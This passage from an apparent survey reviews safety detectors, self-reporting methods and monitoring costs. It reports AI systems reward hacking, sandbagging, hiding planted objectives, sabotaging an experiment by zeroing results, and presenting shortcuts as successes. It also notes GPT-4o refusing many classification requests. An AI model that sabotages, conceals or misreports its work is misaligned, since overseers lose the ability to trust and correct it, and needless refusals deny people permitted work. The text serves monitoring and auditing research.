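| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 0.804 | 0.767 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 0.829 | 0.793 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 0.828 | 0.813 |

For the first column, OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if the labels were right under all of them. OpenAI does not say how many policies it used. With five, a model that was right 86% of the time on each, with independent errors, would score only 47%.

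Finetuning added 12 to 14 points on OpenAI's internal test but only 3 to 4 on the public sets. It may help more with applying several detailed policies than with recognising familiar kinds of toxic text, which the original models already did well. But OpenAI wrote both the policies and the labels for the internal test, and it does not say whether the models had seen those policies in training, so the figures are weak evidence of how the models would perform on someone else's policy.

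OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a policy instead, and suggests training such a classifier for more complex risks. It recommends gpt-oss-safeguard where examples are scarce, where a harm is changing quickly, or where the quality of its labels matters more than speed.

Smaller detectors work in a similar way. For example, the operator gives DynaGuard-8B numbered rules and a transcript, and the detector answers PASS or FAIL, with a few sentences of reasoning about each rule if the operator asks for them. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for detectors that receive their policy in the input, reproduces DynaGuard-8B's instructions.

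A detector may not use the policy it is given, as Llama Guard 3's near-chance results on regulatory rules showed. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took 30% of the unsafe examples in the DynaBench collection, removed the rules they violated and changed their labels to safe. Llama Guard's developers had altered their own examples in the same way.

### Writing out reasoning before the verdict

OpenAI changed both the policy and the reasoning, so its results cannot show what written reasoning contributes on its own. Liu, Gao and colleagues kept ordinary harm labels when they built GuardReasoner. They took about 127,000 labelled examples from four existing collections. Most came from WildGuard's training data, and the rest came from Nvidia's Aegis data, ToxicChat and BeaverTails. For each example, they gave GPT-4o the user's message, the reply and the correct labels, and asked it to write the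 reasoning steps leading to those labels. They then trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to write these steps and then judge whether the message is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the chatbot refused.

Liu, Gao and colleagues then ran a second round of training on hard examples, which were those the trained model got both right and wrong when it answered them several times. They paired a right answer with a wrong one and trained the model to prefer the right one, giving more weight to examples it usually got wrong. For the 8B model, this added only 0.7 points to the average F1.

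GuardReasoner 8B averages 0.841, 20.8 points more than Llama Guard 3, although both start from Llama 3.1 8B. Reasoning explains only part of this gap. A third of the average comes from detecting refusals, which Llama Guard 3 does not do, and the lead is about 14 points on harmful prompts and replies alone. GuardReasoner's training data also included data from the same collections as several of the test sets. On OpenAI's test set, which came from outside those collections, GuardReasoner scored 0.720 and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.797. On replies from outside those collections, GuardReasoner matched or beat Llama Guard 3.

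A better comparison is with models that Liu, Gao and colleagues trained on a mix of the same collections, but on labels alone.

| F1 | Prompts, 3B | Replies, 3B | Prompts, 8B | Replies, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.781 | 0.668 | 0.661 | 0.798 |
| Reasoning and labels, first round | 0.800 | 0.793 | 0.804 | 0.800 |

Reasoning added 14 points on prompts for the 8B model and almost nothing on replies, while the pattern was reversed for the 3B model. Because the gain switched tasks with model size, it looks more like a result of unstable label-only training than a steady benefit of reasoning. The label-only 8B model even did worse on prompts than one trained on WildGuard's data alone, which scored 0.743.

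Written reasoning helps people check the verdicts. Liu, Gao and colleagues showed three annotators a sample of GuardReasoner's apparent mistakes along with its explanations, and the annotators often decided that the original label was wrong. With corrected labels, the 8B model's F1 on prompts rose from 0.811 to 0.899, while Llama Guard 3's rose only from 0.685 to 0.694. This comparison favours GuardReasoner, because the annotators reviewed only its apparent mistakes and had read its explanations. The result still suggests that label errors lower scores on public test sets.

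The same experiments showed that prompted classifiers can reject the task. GPT-4o rejected 37% of the requests to classify a text, apparently because the texts contained harmful material. Liu, Gao and colleagues counted each rejection as a verdict of "harmful" or "refused", which may have distorted GPT-4o's score.

### Replacing written reasoning with internal steps

GuardReasoner writes about 260 tokens before giving its verdict. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) used GuardReasoner's data to train CoLaGuard to reason internally instead of writing its reasoning out.

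Normally a model reads each token it writes as its next input. In an internal step, CoLaGuard skips the token and feeds the final layer's activations back in directly. Pretraining prepared the model for tokens, not for raw activations, so Sai and colleagues blend the two:

next input = *α* × activations + (1 − *α*) × average input for the likely next tokens

They lower *α* from 1 to 0.6 during training, and in the 8B model a small extra network adjusts the blend.

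Training starts with a model that writes all its reasoning. The next stages replace the written steps with internal ones, one at a time from the first, up to six, which is enough for about 80% of the examples. A final stage deletes any written reasoning that is left. The training labels apply only to the remaining text and the verdict, so they don't specify what an internal step should contain.

CoLaGuard 8B averaged an F1 of 0.838 over ten tests, matching a version of GuardReasoner without the second round of training, and used about 13 tokens per case instead of 289. Sai and colleagues report that it leads Llama Guard 3 by 8.2 points, but two of the Llama Guard 3 scores in their comparison appear to be shifted by one column. They give 0.995 on the Aegis set and 0.685 on WildGuard's, while Liu, Gao and colleagues give 0.714 and 0.762. The other Llama Guard 3 scores match exactly. With Liu,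 Gao and colleagues' two values, the lead is about 10 points.

Most of that lead remains when the detector gives its verdict without reasoning first. When Sai and colleagues removed all six internal steps from the finished detector, its average fell only from 0.838 to 0.809, still about 7 points above Llama Guard 3's corrected score. The remaining lead must come from training, though the experiment does not separate the effect of the reasoning examples from that of the larger and more closely matched set of labels.

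RealGuard, from Liu, Li and colleagues, starts from trained GuardReasoner models and replaces their written reasoning with internal steps, one verdict at a time. After each step, the model computes the probability that its reasoning is complete, and it gives its verdicts once that probability passes a threshold. The 8B version takes 1.6 steps on average. As a control, Liu, Li and colleagues trained the same starting models on labels alone. RealGuard's average F1 over the three tasks was higher than the controls' by 1.2 points at 1B, 1.4 at 3B and 2.1 at 8B. The controls had already learned from written reasoning, so the gains measure what internal steps add to such a model, not the total value of reasoning data.

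RealGuard's internal steps are unreadable, so Liu, Li and colleagues trained a separate 1B model to write explanations on request. A language-model judge accepted 88% of the explanations for RealGuard 8B, and 84% when the 1B model saw only the conversation, without RealGuard's activations. An acceptable explanation is therefore poor evidence of how the detector reached its verdict, and one published example is a fluent defence of a wrong decision.

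RealGuard's tests also include Qwen3Guard, which comes from Alibaba's Qwen team and writes no reasoning. It labels each text safe, unsafe or controversial. Controversial texts count as unsafe under a strict reading and as safe under a loose one.

| Detector | Before the verdict | F1, prompts | F1, replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | no reasoning | 0.688 | 0.651 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | no reasoning | 0.655 | 0.644 |
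| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | no reasoning | 0.765 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | no reasoning | 0.837 | 0.791 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | written reasoning | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| CoLaGuard 8B | six internal steps | 0.794 | 0.817 |
| RealGuard 8B | 1.6 internal steps on average | 0.828 | 0.816 |

Qwen3Guard's score on prompts changes by 7 points depending on how its middle label is counted, far more than the differences between the three reasoning detectors. Qwen3Guard does no reasoning before its verdict, yet it performs about as well as the reasoning detectors.

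### Scoring text as it is generated

All the detectors in the table need the complete reply. By then, a chatbot that displays its answer word by word may have shown the user something harmful. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a streaming version of Qwen3Guard with two heads, small output layers that produce a label directly instead of writing it as text. One head labels the user's message, and the operator's software can end the conversation at that point. If the conversation continues, the other head labels each token safe, unsafe or controversial as the chatbot generates it.

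*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) explains why the head matters. Its predecessor wrote out its verdict as text, and repeating that after every token of the reply would multiply the cost by the length of the verdict. The new version puts one linear layer on a model with 0.8 billion parameters. For the token at position *t*, with final activations *h*:

(score for safe, score for unsafe) = softmax(*W h* + *b*)

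Here *W* contains two rows of 1,024 weights, *b* contains two more numbers, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. The activations at each position depend only on the text so far, so a single pass through the reply produces these probabilities at every position. The head resembles a probe, but it reads the detector's activations rather than the monitored model's, so a second model still has to run.

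A streaming detector has to judge a reply before it is finished. Under HaloGuard's instructions, a reply is unsafe if it first refuses and then complies. Such a reply may look harmless for several sentences, and the detector can stop only the text that comes after its score rises.

### Training on one harm and testing on another

Every detector above learned from thousands of labelled examples of the harms it was meant to find. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) tested how much training on examples of one harm helps a model detect another. They finetuned Qwen3 models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters using LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. Each model read a description of what to look for and a transcript, then answered 1 or 0. The training loss was computed only on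 that answer token. As with ShieldGemma, the score compared the probabilities of the two answers.

The main training set contained about 50,000 synthetic conversations labelled for cyber harm, such as requests for help with phishing or ransomware. Another set of the same size covered chemical weapons. The target data consisted of 4,000 transcripts of AI agents doing coding tasks, in some of which the agent also did something dangerous that nobody had asked for. The agent transcripts used for training came from two environments, and those used for testing came from two others.

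Training on cyber harm alone recovered 75% of the improvement that came from training on agent transcripts. For example, if training on agent transcripts raised AUROC from 0.70 to 0.90, training on cyber harm alone would raise it to 0.85. Of the other training topics, cyber harm was the closest to the target and transferred best.

Some of the transfer may have little to do with harm. As a control, Martin and Roger trained a model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. It did surprisingly well at spotting reasoning in which a model worked on a hidden maths problem while answering a biology question. Martin and Roger attribute this partly to the original model's badly calibrated scores on that task. Practice at giving one-token verdicts, whatever the topic, may also explain some of the improvement. Rewording the instructions or asking for "yes" and "no" instead of 1 and 0 left performance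 unchanged, so the models had not merely memorised a format.

When some agent transcripts were available for training, adding cyber examples still improved performance on the agent test, even with 14 times as many cyber examples as agent examples. Martin and Roger also edited users' messages in the cyber data to include text designed to fool the classifier. The model trained on this data coped better with similar text in the agents' messages, although the size of the effect depended on the training settings.

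The one-token training also improved the answers models gave after reasoning. After training on cyber harm only, the 8B model's AUROC in reasoning mode rose from 0.84 to 0.94, although no training example contained reasoning. In repeated attempts at the same transcript, the original model identified an agent's side task only occasionally, while a model trained on one-token verdicts identified it nearly every time and was more likely to give a high score when it did. Scores for harmless transcripts rose slightly but stayed well below the threshold.

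Martin and Roger compared one-token training with reinforcement learning on the reasoning itself, and the two did about equally well. One-token training followed by reinforcement learning did best. They tuned the reinforcement learning only a little and do not present their method as a replacement for it. The result raises the possibility that labels alone could teach GuardReasoner and its successors much of what the written rationales were supposed to teach.

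### When the trained model ignores the question

Training on a single task produced two failures. In one, which Martin and Roger call overflowing, a model trained on the question "Is this a cyber attack?" also answered yes to conversations about chemical weapons and to misinformation. It had learned an idea of harm that was broader than cyber attacks.

In the other failure, sticking, the model kept answering the question it was trained on. Martin and Roger gave it cyber conversations like those in its training data but asked, "Is the user French?" The trained model still said yes to the harmful ones, although it had answered correctly before training. The agent transcripts did not cause this problem, because they looked different enough from the cyber data.

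Both failures plausibly have the same cause. The question never changed during training, so the model could get every label right without reading it. General instruction training, in which a model practises many unrelated requests, removes this shortcut because the right response depends on the request. When Martin and Roger added such training afterwards, it largely corrected both failures and only slightly reduced accuracy on the original task.

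The order of the training data matters because training normally averages the error over all tokens in a batch, which gives short examples little weight. In one experiment, 3,000 classification examples contributed one token each, the verdict, while 200,000 instruction examples contributed about 800 million tokens in total. When the two sets were shuffled together, the verdicts had almost no influence. Models trained on the classification examples first kept most of the benefit through the much longer instruction training. Giving each verdict 125 times its normal weight worked as well.

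The altered examples in Llama Guard's training also counter overflowing, but they do not train the model on questions like the one about French users. Instruction training covers far more kinds of question but does not specifically teach the boundaries between harms. The two remedies could be combined, though nobody has published a comparison of them.

### Detecting harms without examples

The 75% result is encouraging for an operator who can describe a harm but has no examples of it. However, the result relied heavily on the description, so someone had to anticipate the harm first. The instructions for the agent test named side tasks, sabotage and attempts to evade oversight, and listed warning signs such as a final report that leaves out something the agent did.

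Overflowing could in principle help detect harms that nobody thought of, since a model trained on cyber attacks also flagged chemical weapons without being asked to. But the operator does not choose what else the detector flags, and under a narrow policy every such flag is a false positive. An operator who wants wide coverage is safer asking a broad question of a model whose answers still depend on the question.

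The evidence also comes from favourable conditions. Almost all the experiments used one family of models. A model generated the cyber conversations under instructions to produce clear-cut cases, and the dangerous agents were following side tasks that researchers had planted. Martin and Roger measured the transfer to agent transcripts with ordinary AUROC, so less than 75% of the gain could transfer at a false positive rate of 1% or less.

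An operator who has conversations but no labels can train a model on labels it produces itself. Martin and Roger had a model label a dataset in reasoning mode, trained it to give those labels as one-token verdicts, and repeated this five times. The result performed nearly as well as a model trained on the true labels. The method depends on the model recognising the harm at least some of the time when it reasons, because otherwise it would learn to call the harm safe. The operator still needs at least a few reliably labelled cases to choose a sound threshold and find out what the detector misses.

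## Models trained to judge or report their own behaviour

Every detector described so far runs a second model on what the monitored model read or wrote. A developer can instead train the monitored model to recognise its own bad output. Researchers have built a classifier into the model, taught the model to end each answer with a verdict, and taught it to report on its conduct when asked. The classifier and the verdict judge text, as Llama Guard does, while a report can also cover things the visible text does not show, such as a secret instruction.

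### A classifier inside the chatbot

This idea is older than Llama Guard. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, gave a chatbot two output layers on top of the same shared layers. One is the usual layer that gives a probability for each possible next token. The other estimates, for each of those tokens, the probability that the text would still be acceptable if the chatbot chose it. The chatbot combines the two:

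P(token) = P_language(token) × P_acceptable(token)^*γ* / *Z*

*Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1, and *γ* sets how strongly the classifier affects them. Suppose the usual layer gives an insult a probability of 0.4 and a polite word 0.2, while the classifier rates them 0.1 and 0.9. With *γ* = 1 the products are 0.04 and 0.18, so the polite word becomes more than four times as likely as the insult.

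Training alternates between ordinary text, which updates the first layer, and labelled text, which updates the classifier. Both also update the shared layers. Arora and colleagues tested the method on a 400-million-parameter chatbot, using toxic Wikipedia comments as the user's messages. A separately trained classifier evaluated the replies. The table also includes three methods that use a second model with 300 million parameters. The reranker chooses among finished replies, FUDGE rescores the ten most likely tokens at every step, and PACER does both.

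| Method | Replies judged safe | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 60.7% | 0.228 |
| Reranker | 74.6% | 0.247 |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | 1.988 |
| PACER | 73.1% | 3.726 |
| DIRECTOR | 90.3% | 0.316 |
| DIRECTOR, language model frozen | 77.5% | 0.523 |

DIRECTOR produced safe replies most often and did about as well as the original chatbot in ordinary conversation. When people judged 150 pairs of replies, they rated 107 of DIRECTOR's safe, compared with 54 of the original's. The version with a frozen language model scored 13 points lower, so a large part of the benefit depended on changing the chatbot itself. The timings are rough, since freezing parameters during training should not make replies slower.

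DIRECTOR steers the chatbot away from bad text but does not notify the operator when it does so. An operator who wants to investigate a user or review a conversation still needs a judgement of whether the behaviour was undesirable.

### A verdict after each answer

*Self-Guard* (2023) trains a model to review each answer it writes and add a tag calling the answer harmful or harmless. A simple filter reads the tag, removes it and shows or withholds the answer accordingly. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse based on the request. Because the tag comes after the answer, the model can also take into account what it wrote.

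Having the model tag its own answer allows response classification without a second model, and the tag adds only a few tokens. However, the operator has to hold back the whole answer until the tag arrives. Because the same model produces both, a jailbreak that influences the answer may also influence the tag, whereas a separate detector would require a separate attack.

### Confessions

In December 2025 OpenAI described how it trained GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, to write "confessions". After answering, the model receives a fixed request to list the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed, assess whether it followed them, and mention any uncertainty. Another language model scores the confession for accuracy. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

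OpenAI mixed training to confess misbehaviour into its usual reinforcement learning, then tested GPT-5 Thinking in situations unlike those in training. The misbehaviour it looked for included reward hacking, where a model gets a high score from a grader in a way the grader's designers did not intend. The model already confessed fairly reliably before this training, which improved its reliability modestly. False confessions also rose slightly on some tests.

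The improvement may come from the trained model being more thorough and have little to do with honesty. OpenAI checked the failed confessions from before and after the training and found only confusion and ambiguous cases, with no deliberate omissions in either set. More thorough confessions are still useful to an operator, but the result does not show that the method would work on a model that lies about its conduct.

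In a further experiment that comes closer to that case, the model learned during training to trick a weak grader meant to check the number of words in each line. The grader caught fewer and fewer of the wrong answers, while the model's confessions eventually reported nearly all of them. OpenAI did not repeat the run without confession training, so the honest reports might have appeared anyway.

### Teaching a model to admit a hidden objective

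*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) finetuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations based on 385 school-level questions. Each question appeared twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model always replied honestly. The training covered both the initial answer and the honest reply, so GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers and then admit them.

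The test was very different. Li and colleagues gave the model four long tasks. In each, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) set a second objective and told the model to keep it confidential. In one task, the model had to organise a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. Afterwards they asked the model directly whether it had a hidden objective, and asked the same question of models given only the ordinary task.

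| | GPT-4.1 | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for admitting a hidden objective | 0 | 0.98 |
| False admissions without one | – | 0–1% |
| Details of the objective revealed, by task | 0% | 28–100% |
| Follows the system prompt when the user contradicts it | 72% | 61% |

The researchers got the details by asking a fixed series of four questions, the first of them multiple-choice. On three of the four tasks, the model revealed just as much when the researchers also supplied an innocent cover story. Questions about harm worked less well than questions about hidden objectives, partly because some of the objectives, such as booking an expensive airline, were not obviously harmful.

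Li and colleagues also investigated why such simple training transferred so widely. When they inserted the false answers themselves and trained the model only on the admissions, it revealed no details on any task. GPT-4.1 admitted such errors 99% of the time before training, so there was little dishonesty to correct. Training on false answers alone lowered that figure to 72%, which suggests that the full method first makes the model less honest and then trains it to be honest again.

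Another experiment used hard questions on which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training it to call the correct answer true, against its apparent belief, mostly removed the transfer, while training it to call its own wrong answer true restored much of the transfer. The behaviour that transferred was therefore closer to saying what the model believes than to getting facts right.

The near-perfect F1 has two limitations. First, the objective was in the system prompt, so the model only had to repeat what it could read. Its admissions revealed what it had been told to do, whether or not it had done it. Second, finetuning made the model less likely to follow system prompts in general, and the instruction to keep the objective secret was in the system prompt. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause.

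A false positive rate of up to 1% could still make the method unsuitable for routine use, because false admissions at that rate would far outnumber true ones where hidden objectives are rare. The control tests, with 20 transcripts per task, are too small to establish a much lower rate.

### Reporting behaviour learned in training

A model may also learn an undesirable behaviour from its training data, with no instruction it could repeat. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by training an adapter, a small set of added parameters that makes a model describe what it learned in finetuning. They first made hundreds of finetuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter across all the copies to make each one describe its own behaviour.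 Finally, they trained the adapter to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones.

The main test was AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were further trained not to admit them. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. When the agent used the adapter, one of its guesses was right in 59% of investigations, a modest lead over the 53% for the next-best tool. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models, but an investigator who doesn't already know the behaviour has to distinguish that description from the wrong ones.

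The adapter also worked on attacks unlike anything in its training. Shenoy and colleagues finetuned nine models to answer harmful requests written in a cipher but otherwise behave normally. A summary of the adapter's reports, limited to five guesses, included the loss of refusals in 57.8% of trials. Individual reports were right only 7 to 28% of the time, and none mentioned the cipher.

False reports were common in a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The adapter produced reports of some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers from two models that sandbagged, and in 15.8% of answers from comparable models that did not. A single report is therefore weak evidence, but many reports from one model can justify a closer look. This makes the method better suited to auditing a model before release than to checking individual conversations.

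The adapter was also better at finding behaviours that finetuning had added than ones already present in the model it was trained on. For two AuditBench behaviours, the reporting rates were 22% and 26% when the researchers added the behaviour after training the adapter, and 8% and 10% when it had been there from the start. Direct questions produced a rate of 0%. The 8% and 10% rates are more relevant to a developer if the unwanted behaviour predates the version chosen as the starting point.

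### What the model may know

The main argument for self-reports is that the model may have information that no outside reader has. For example, its activations may still carry the reason for an odd shortcut when a detector has only the finished code. Anthropic describes a case in which Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an AI experiment and sabotaged it by replacing the intended numbers with zeros. The run looked successful. The model disclosed what it had done without special training, but only when someone directly asked it to attest to its work.

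*BAITBENCH* (2026) suggests that AI agents often, but far from always, notice when they are reward hacking. The benchmark offers agents tempting shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. In 681 runs that two judges both classed as reward hacking, a language model searched the agents' written comments for signs that they had noticed. The agents identified the shortcut or questioned its validity in 59.3% of the runs. The comments in the other 40.7% showed no such recognition, although an agent may notice something without writing it down. In 42.7% of all the runs, the agents identified the shortcut and still presented it as a success, so honesty training might have taught them to report what they had noticed.

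The most dangerous behaviour may be the easiest to report. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model pursuing a harmful goal over many conversations without being caught may need to be aware of the goal in order to plan. But they consider it likely that someone could train a model to have a harmful goal without being aware enough of it to report it, even if the model were honest.

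### When self-reports fail

A model can explain a mistake fluently and still be wrong about its cause. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on guessing which of several texts a teenager had written, then revealed the answer and asked them to explain their errors. DeepSeek V4 referred to stereotypes in 68 of 114 explanations, far more often than any other model. It also had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence when it judged texts without knowing the answer. This shows that a convincing self-diagnosis is poor evidence of good judgement. It does not show that the model failed to learn from its explanations, because each session started afresh.

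Models can also report cheating when they did nothing wrong. *HACKTRACE* (2026) compares two penalties for reward hacking during the training of a coding model, one based on the model's self-report and the other on a detector trained on the model's behaviour. Honest, successful solutions received an average cheating score of 0.30 from the self-report and 0.007 from the detector. Late in a longer run, however, cheating made up about 1% of attempts under either penalty, and the difference in honest successes was within the margin of error.

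Concealment is hard to rule out. Penalising a model for what it admits can train it to stop admitting things, so OpenAI keeps the reward for confessing separate from the reward for the task. But this only helps if the scorer can recognise an honest confession. If the model hides something the scorer cannot detect, a false confession earns the full reward, and further training can reinforce the lie.

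A model may also report its habits without reporting the objective behind them. Shenoy and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained to exploit 52 biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. The model reported exploiting 16 of the biases with the adapter and 2 without it. It never reported that its objective was to get high scores.

### Models trained to misbehave on purpose

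Researchers rarely have examples of a capable model that developed a harmful goal by accident, so they deliberately train models to misbehave and call them model organisms. Because they know which behaviour they trained into the model, they can check whether a report of it is correct. This makes model organisms useful for comparing methods and finding failures. AuditBench, for example, could show that the adapter is better than other tools at recovering a set of planted behaviours.

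A failed confession is harder to interpret because the model may not have been lying. Suppose a developer finetunes a model to say that the sky is green. The model might still represent the sky as blue and lie, it might have come to believe the claim, or it might have learned the sentence as a reflex. Only the first is a lie that honesty training could correct. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. They also found that introspection was unreliable in Llama 3.3 70B, the usual starting point for model organisms and the one Shenoy and colleagues used.

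Cooney and colleagues built 13 new model organisms whose written reasoning shows what they believe. One believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it writes in its reasoning that it should use feminine endings, and then uses them. When asked directly about the user's gender, it writes in its reasoning that it knows but should deny it, and then tells the user that it has no information. This reasoning gives the researchers good grounds for calling the answer a lie.

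This solution is circular, as they acknowledge. To prove that a model holds a hidden belief, researchers must already have some way to detect it, so they can only build model organisms whose lies are visible somewhere. A model that keeps the belief out of its reasoning as well as its answers would not qualify, though this case matters most. The same problem affects tests of deception probes, which read a model's activations for signs of lying. Success on model organisms therefore cannot establish how often a self-report would expose a model that had learned on its own to conceal things.

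### Cost and side effects

The extra computation for a self-report depends on the length of the report, because the model has already processed the conversation. A separate detector must read the conversation again, but it can be much smaller. Computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a report of *r* tokens from a model with *N* parameters costs about as much as a detector with *n* parameters reading

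*L* = *rN* / *n* tokens.

For a 300-token report from a 70-billion-parameter model and a detector the size of Llama Guard, the break-even conversation length *L* is 3,000 tokens. The detector uses less compute on a short chat, and the report uses less on an agent's transcript of 50,000 tokens. This assumes that the operator has kept the model's activations from the conversation. Otherwise the large model has to process the whole conversation again, which removes the report's advantage.

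The amount of training required varies much more. Li and colleagues needed only 770 examples and three passes through them, while Shenoy and colleagues had to finetune hundreds of models before training one adapter. The adapter then works on other models finetuned from the same base, so a developer who audits many versions doesn't have to repeat this work for each one.

Obedience to system prompts fell from 72% to 61%, a side effect of the kind Cunningham and colleagues warned of. The drop is serious for operators who rely on those prompts to set their own rules. Li and colleagues found no significant loss on three difficult tests of knowledge and mathematics once they told the model to reason step by step. Finetuning also did not make the model less likely to carry out the hidden objective, so the operator gets a report of the behaviour but no protection against it.

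A developer can avoid most side effects by keeping the self-report training out of the deployed model. Shenoy and colleagues attach their adapter only during an audit. Li and colleagues also had their finetuned copy answer questions about transcripts from the original GPT-4.1, as if it had produced them. The copy detected hidden objectives slightly less well, revealed fewer details, and was no longer robust to cover stories on every task. This approach also requires a second large model to read the whole transcript, which self-reports were meant to avoid. A partially retrained detector would reduce the extra computation.

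## What detection costs: calculations and measured times

A detector uses computation, time and memory for every conversation it checks. Labelling data and training the detector also take resources, but the developer does this only once, or once per monitored model. Probes mainly reduce the resources used per conversation, and only for someone who already runs the monitored model.

### Counting the operations

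To process one token, a language model multiplies each of its parameters by a number and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, so a model with *N* parameters needs about 2*N* FLOPs per token. A detector with 8 billion parameters, such as Llama Guard 3, needs

2 × 8 × 10^9 = 1.6 × 10^10 FLOPs per token,

and a 70-billion-parameter model needs 1.4 × 10^11.

This rule leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. McKenzie and colleagues estimate it at 2*mdS* FLOPs per token for Llama models, where *m* is the number of layers, *d* is the width (how many numbers each layer computes per token) and *S* is the length of the text in tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of width 4,096, that is 262,144 × *S*. At 4,000 tokens, the upper limit in their data, this adds about 7% to the rule's figure,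 and they ignore it. At 50,000 tokens, a plausible length for an AI agent's transcript, it adds 82%. Gemma 3 models need less of this computation because most of their layers relate each token only to those a limited distance before it. By the same formulas, Gemma 3 12B uses slightly less computation per token than Llama 3.1 8B on a 50,000-token transcript, even though it has 50% more parameters.

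The attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues consists of two lists of 8,192 numbers, matching the width of Llama 3.3 70B. For each token, the probe multiplies the activations by the first list and adds up the products, which determines how much weight the token gets. It does the same with the second list to get a score for the token. The final score is the weighted average over all tokens. McKenzie and colleagues count 2 × 8,192 = 16,384 FLOPs per token for this, so the 8B detector needs

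1.6 × 10^10 / 16,384 ≈ 980,000

times as much. This is the calculation behind their claim that probes are about a million times cheaper. It slightly favours the probe, because they count a multiplication and an addition as two operations for language models but as one for probes. Counting both the same way gives the probe 32,768 FLOPs and a ratio of about half a million, which would hardly change anyone's decision.

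Two assumptions matter far more than that factor of two. McKenzie and colleagues leave out the compute used for training, and they assume that obtaining the activations takes no extra compute because the monitored model has already processed exactly this conversation in exactly this format. Running Llama 3.3 70B just to obtain activations takes 1.4 × 10^11 FLOPs per token, nearly nine times as many as the 8B detector uses. This is necessary, for example, when an operator wants to check old conversations whose activations nobody saved. Stopping at layer 31 of 80, the layer the probe reads, would reduce the compute to about 39% of a full pass, still more than three times what the 8B detector uses.

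Reusing activations could also reduce the computation needed for a prompted classifier. McKenzie and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B the conversation in a new format, so the model had to process all of it again. They note that keeping the original format and adding the question at the end could reduce computation, though they don't know how this would affect performance. As with self-reports, the amount of computation would depend on the length of the added text. A 30-token question would need as much computation as an 8B detector uses on about 260 tokens, so the detector would need less only for conversations shorter than that.

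### The detector's share of the bill

The ratio of a million compares two detectors, but an operator also has to run the monitored model. If that model has *N* parameters, a detector with *n* parameters that reads every token once adds a fraction *n*/*N* to its computation. An 8B detector therefore adds about 11% to the computation of a 70B model and 267% to that of a 3B model.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, *N* is the number of parameters used per token. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) trained probes on two such models and one ordinary one, Llama 3.2 3B. The table gives the formula's results for these three models and for Llama 3.3 70B.

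| Monitored model | Total parameters | Used per token | Computation added by an 8B detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 11% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 3.6 billion | 222% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 267% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 3 billion | 267% |

Replacing the 8B detector with a probe reduces the combined computation of chatbot and detector by about 10% for the 70B model and by about 73% for the models that use 3 billion parameters per token. The computational argument for probes is therefore strongest for chatbots that use little computation themselves. An operator with a very large model may decide that a better detector is worth a tenth of the total computation.

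A partially retrained detector falls between the two in computation. If it retrains the last *k* of the monitored model's *m* layers, it adds roughly *k*/*m* of that model's computation, because only those layers have to run twice. On an 80-layer 70B model, nine retrained layers add about as much computation as a separate 8B detector. On Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, nine retrained layers would add 32%, compared with 267% for the separate detector.

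### Reading the same text more than once

The formula assumes that the detector reads each token once, but ShieldGemma needs a separate run for each type of harm. With four harms, a 1,000-token conversation and a 100-token principle for each harm, it processes 4 × 1,100 = 4,400 tokens. With the 9B version, this takes about 57% of the compute that a 70B monitored model needs for the conversation.

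The operator can avoid most of the repetition with prompt caching, which keeps the activations for a shared beginning and processes only the different endings. For a conversation of *C* tokens and *k* harms with *q* tokens of policy each, the total falls from *k*(*C* + *q*) to *C* + *kq* tokens. In the example, the total falls from 4,400 tokens to 1,400, and the computation falls to about 18% of the monitored model's.

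The amount of computation saved depends on the order of the input. ShieldGemma's instructions place the conversation before the principle, so the four runs can share the processing of the conversation. Llama Guard's input starts with the categories, so changing the list means processing the conversation again. However, one run covers all the categories, and an operator who always uses the same list can cache it once for all conversations. A probe needs another pair of lists and another 16,384 FLOPs per token for each additional harm.

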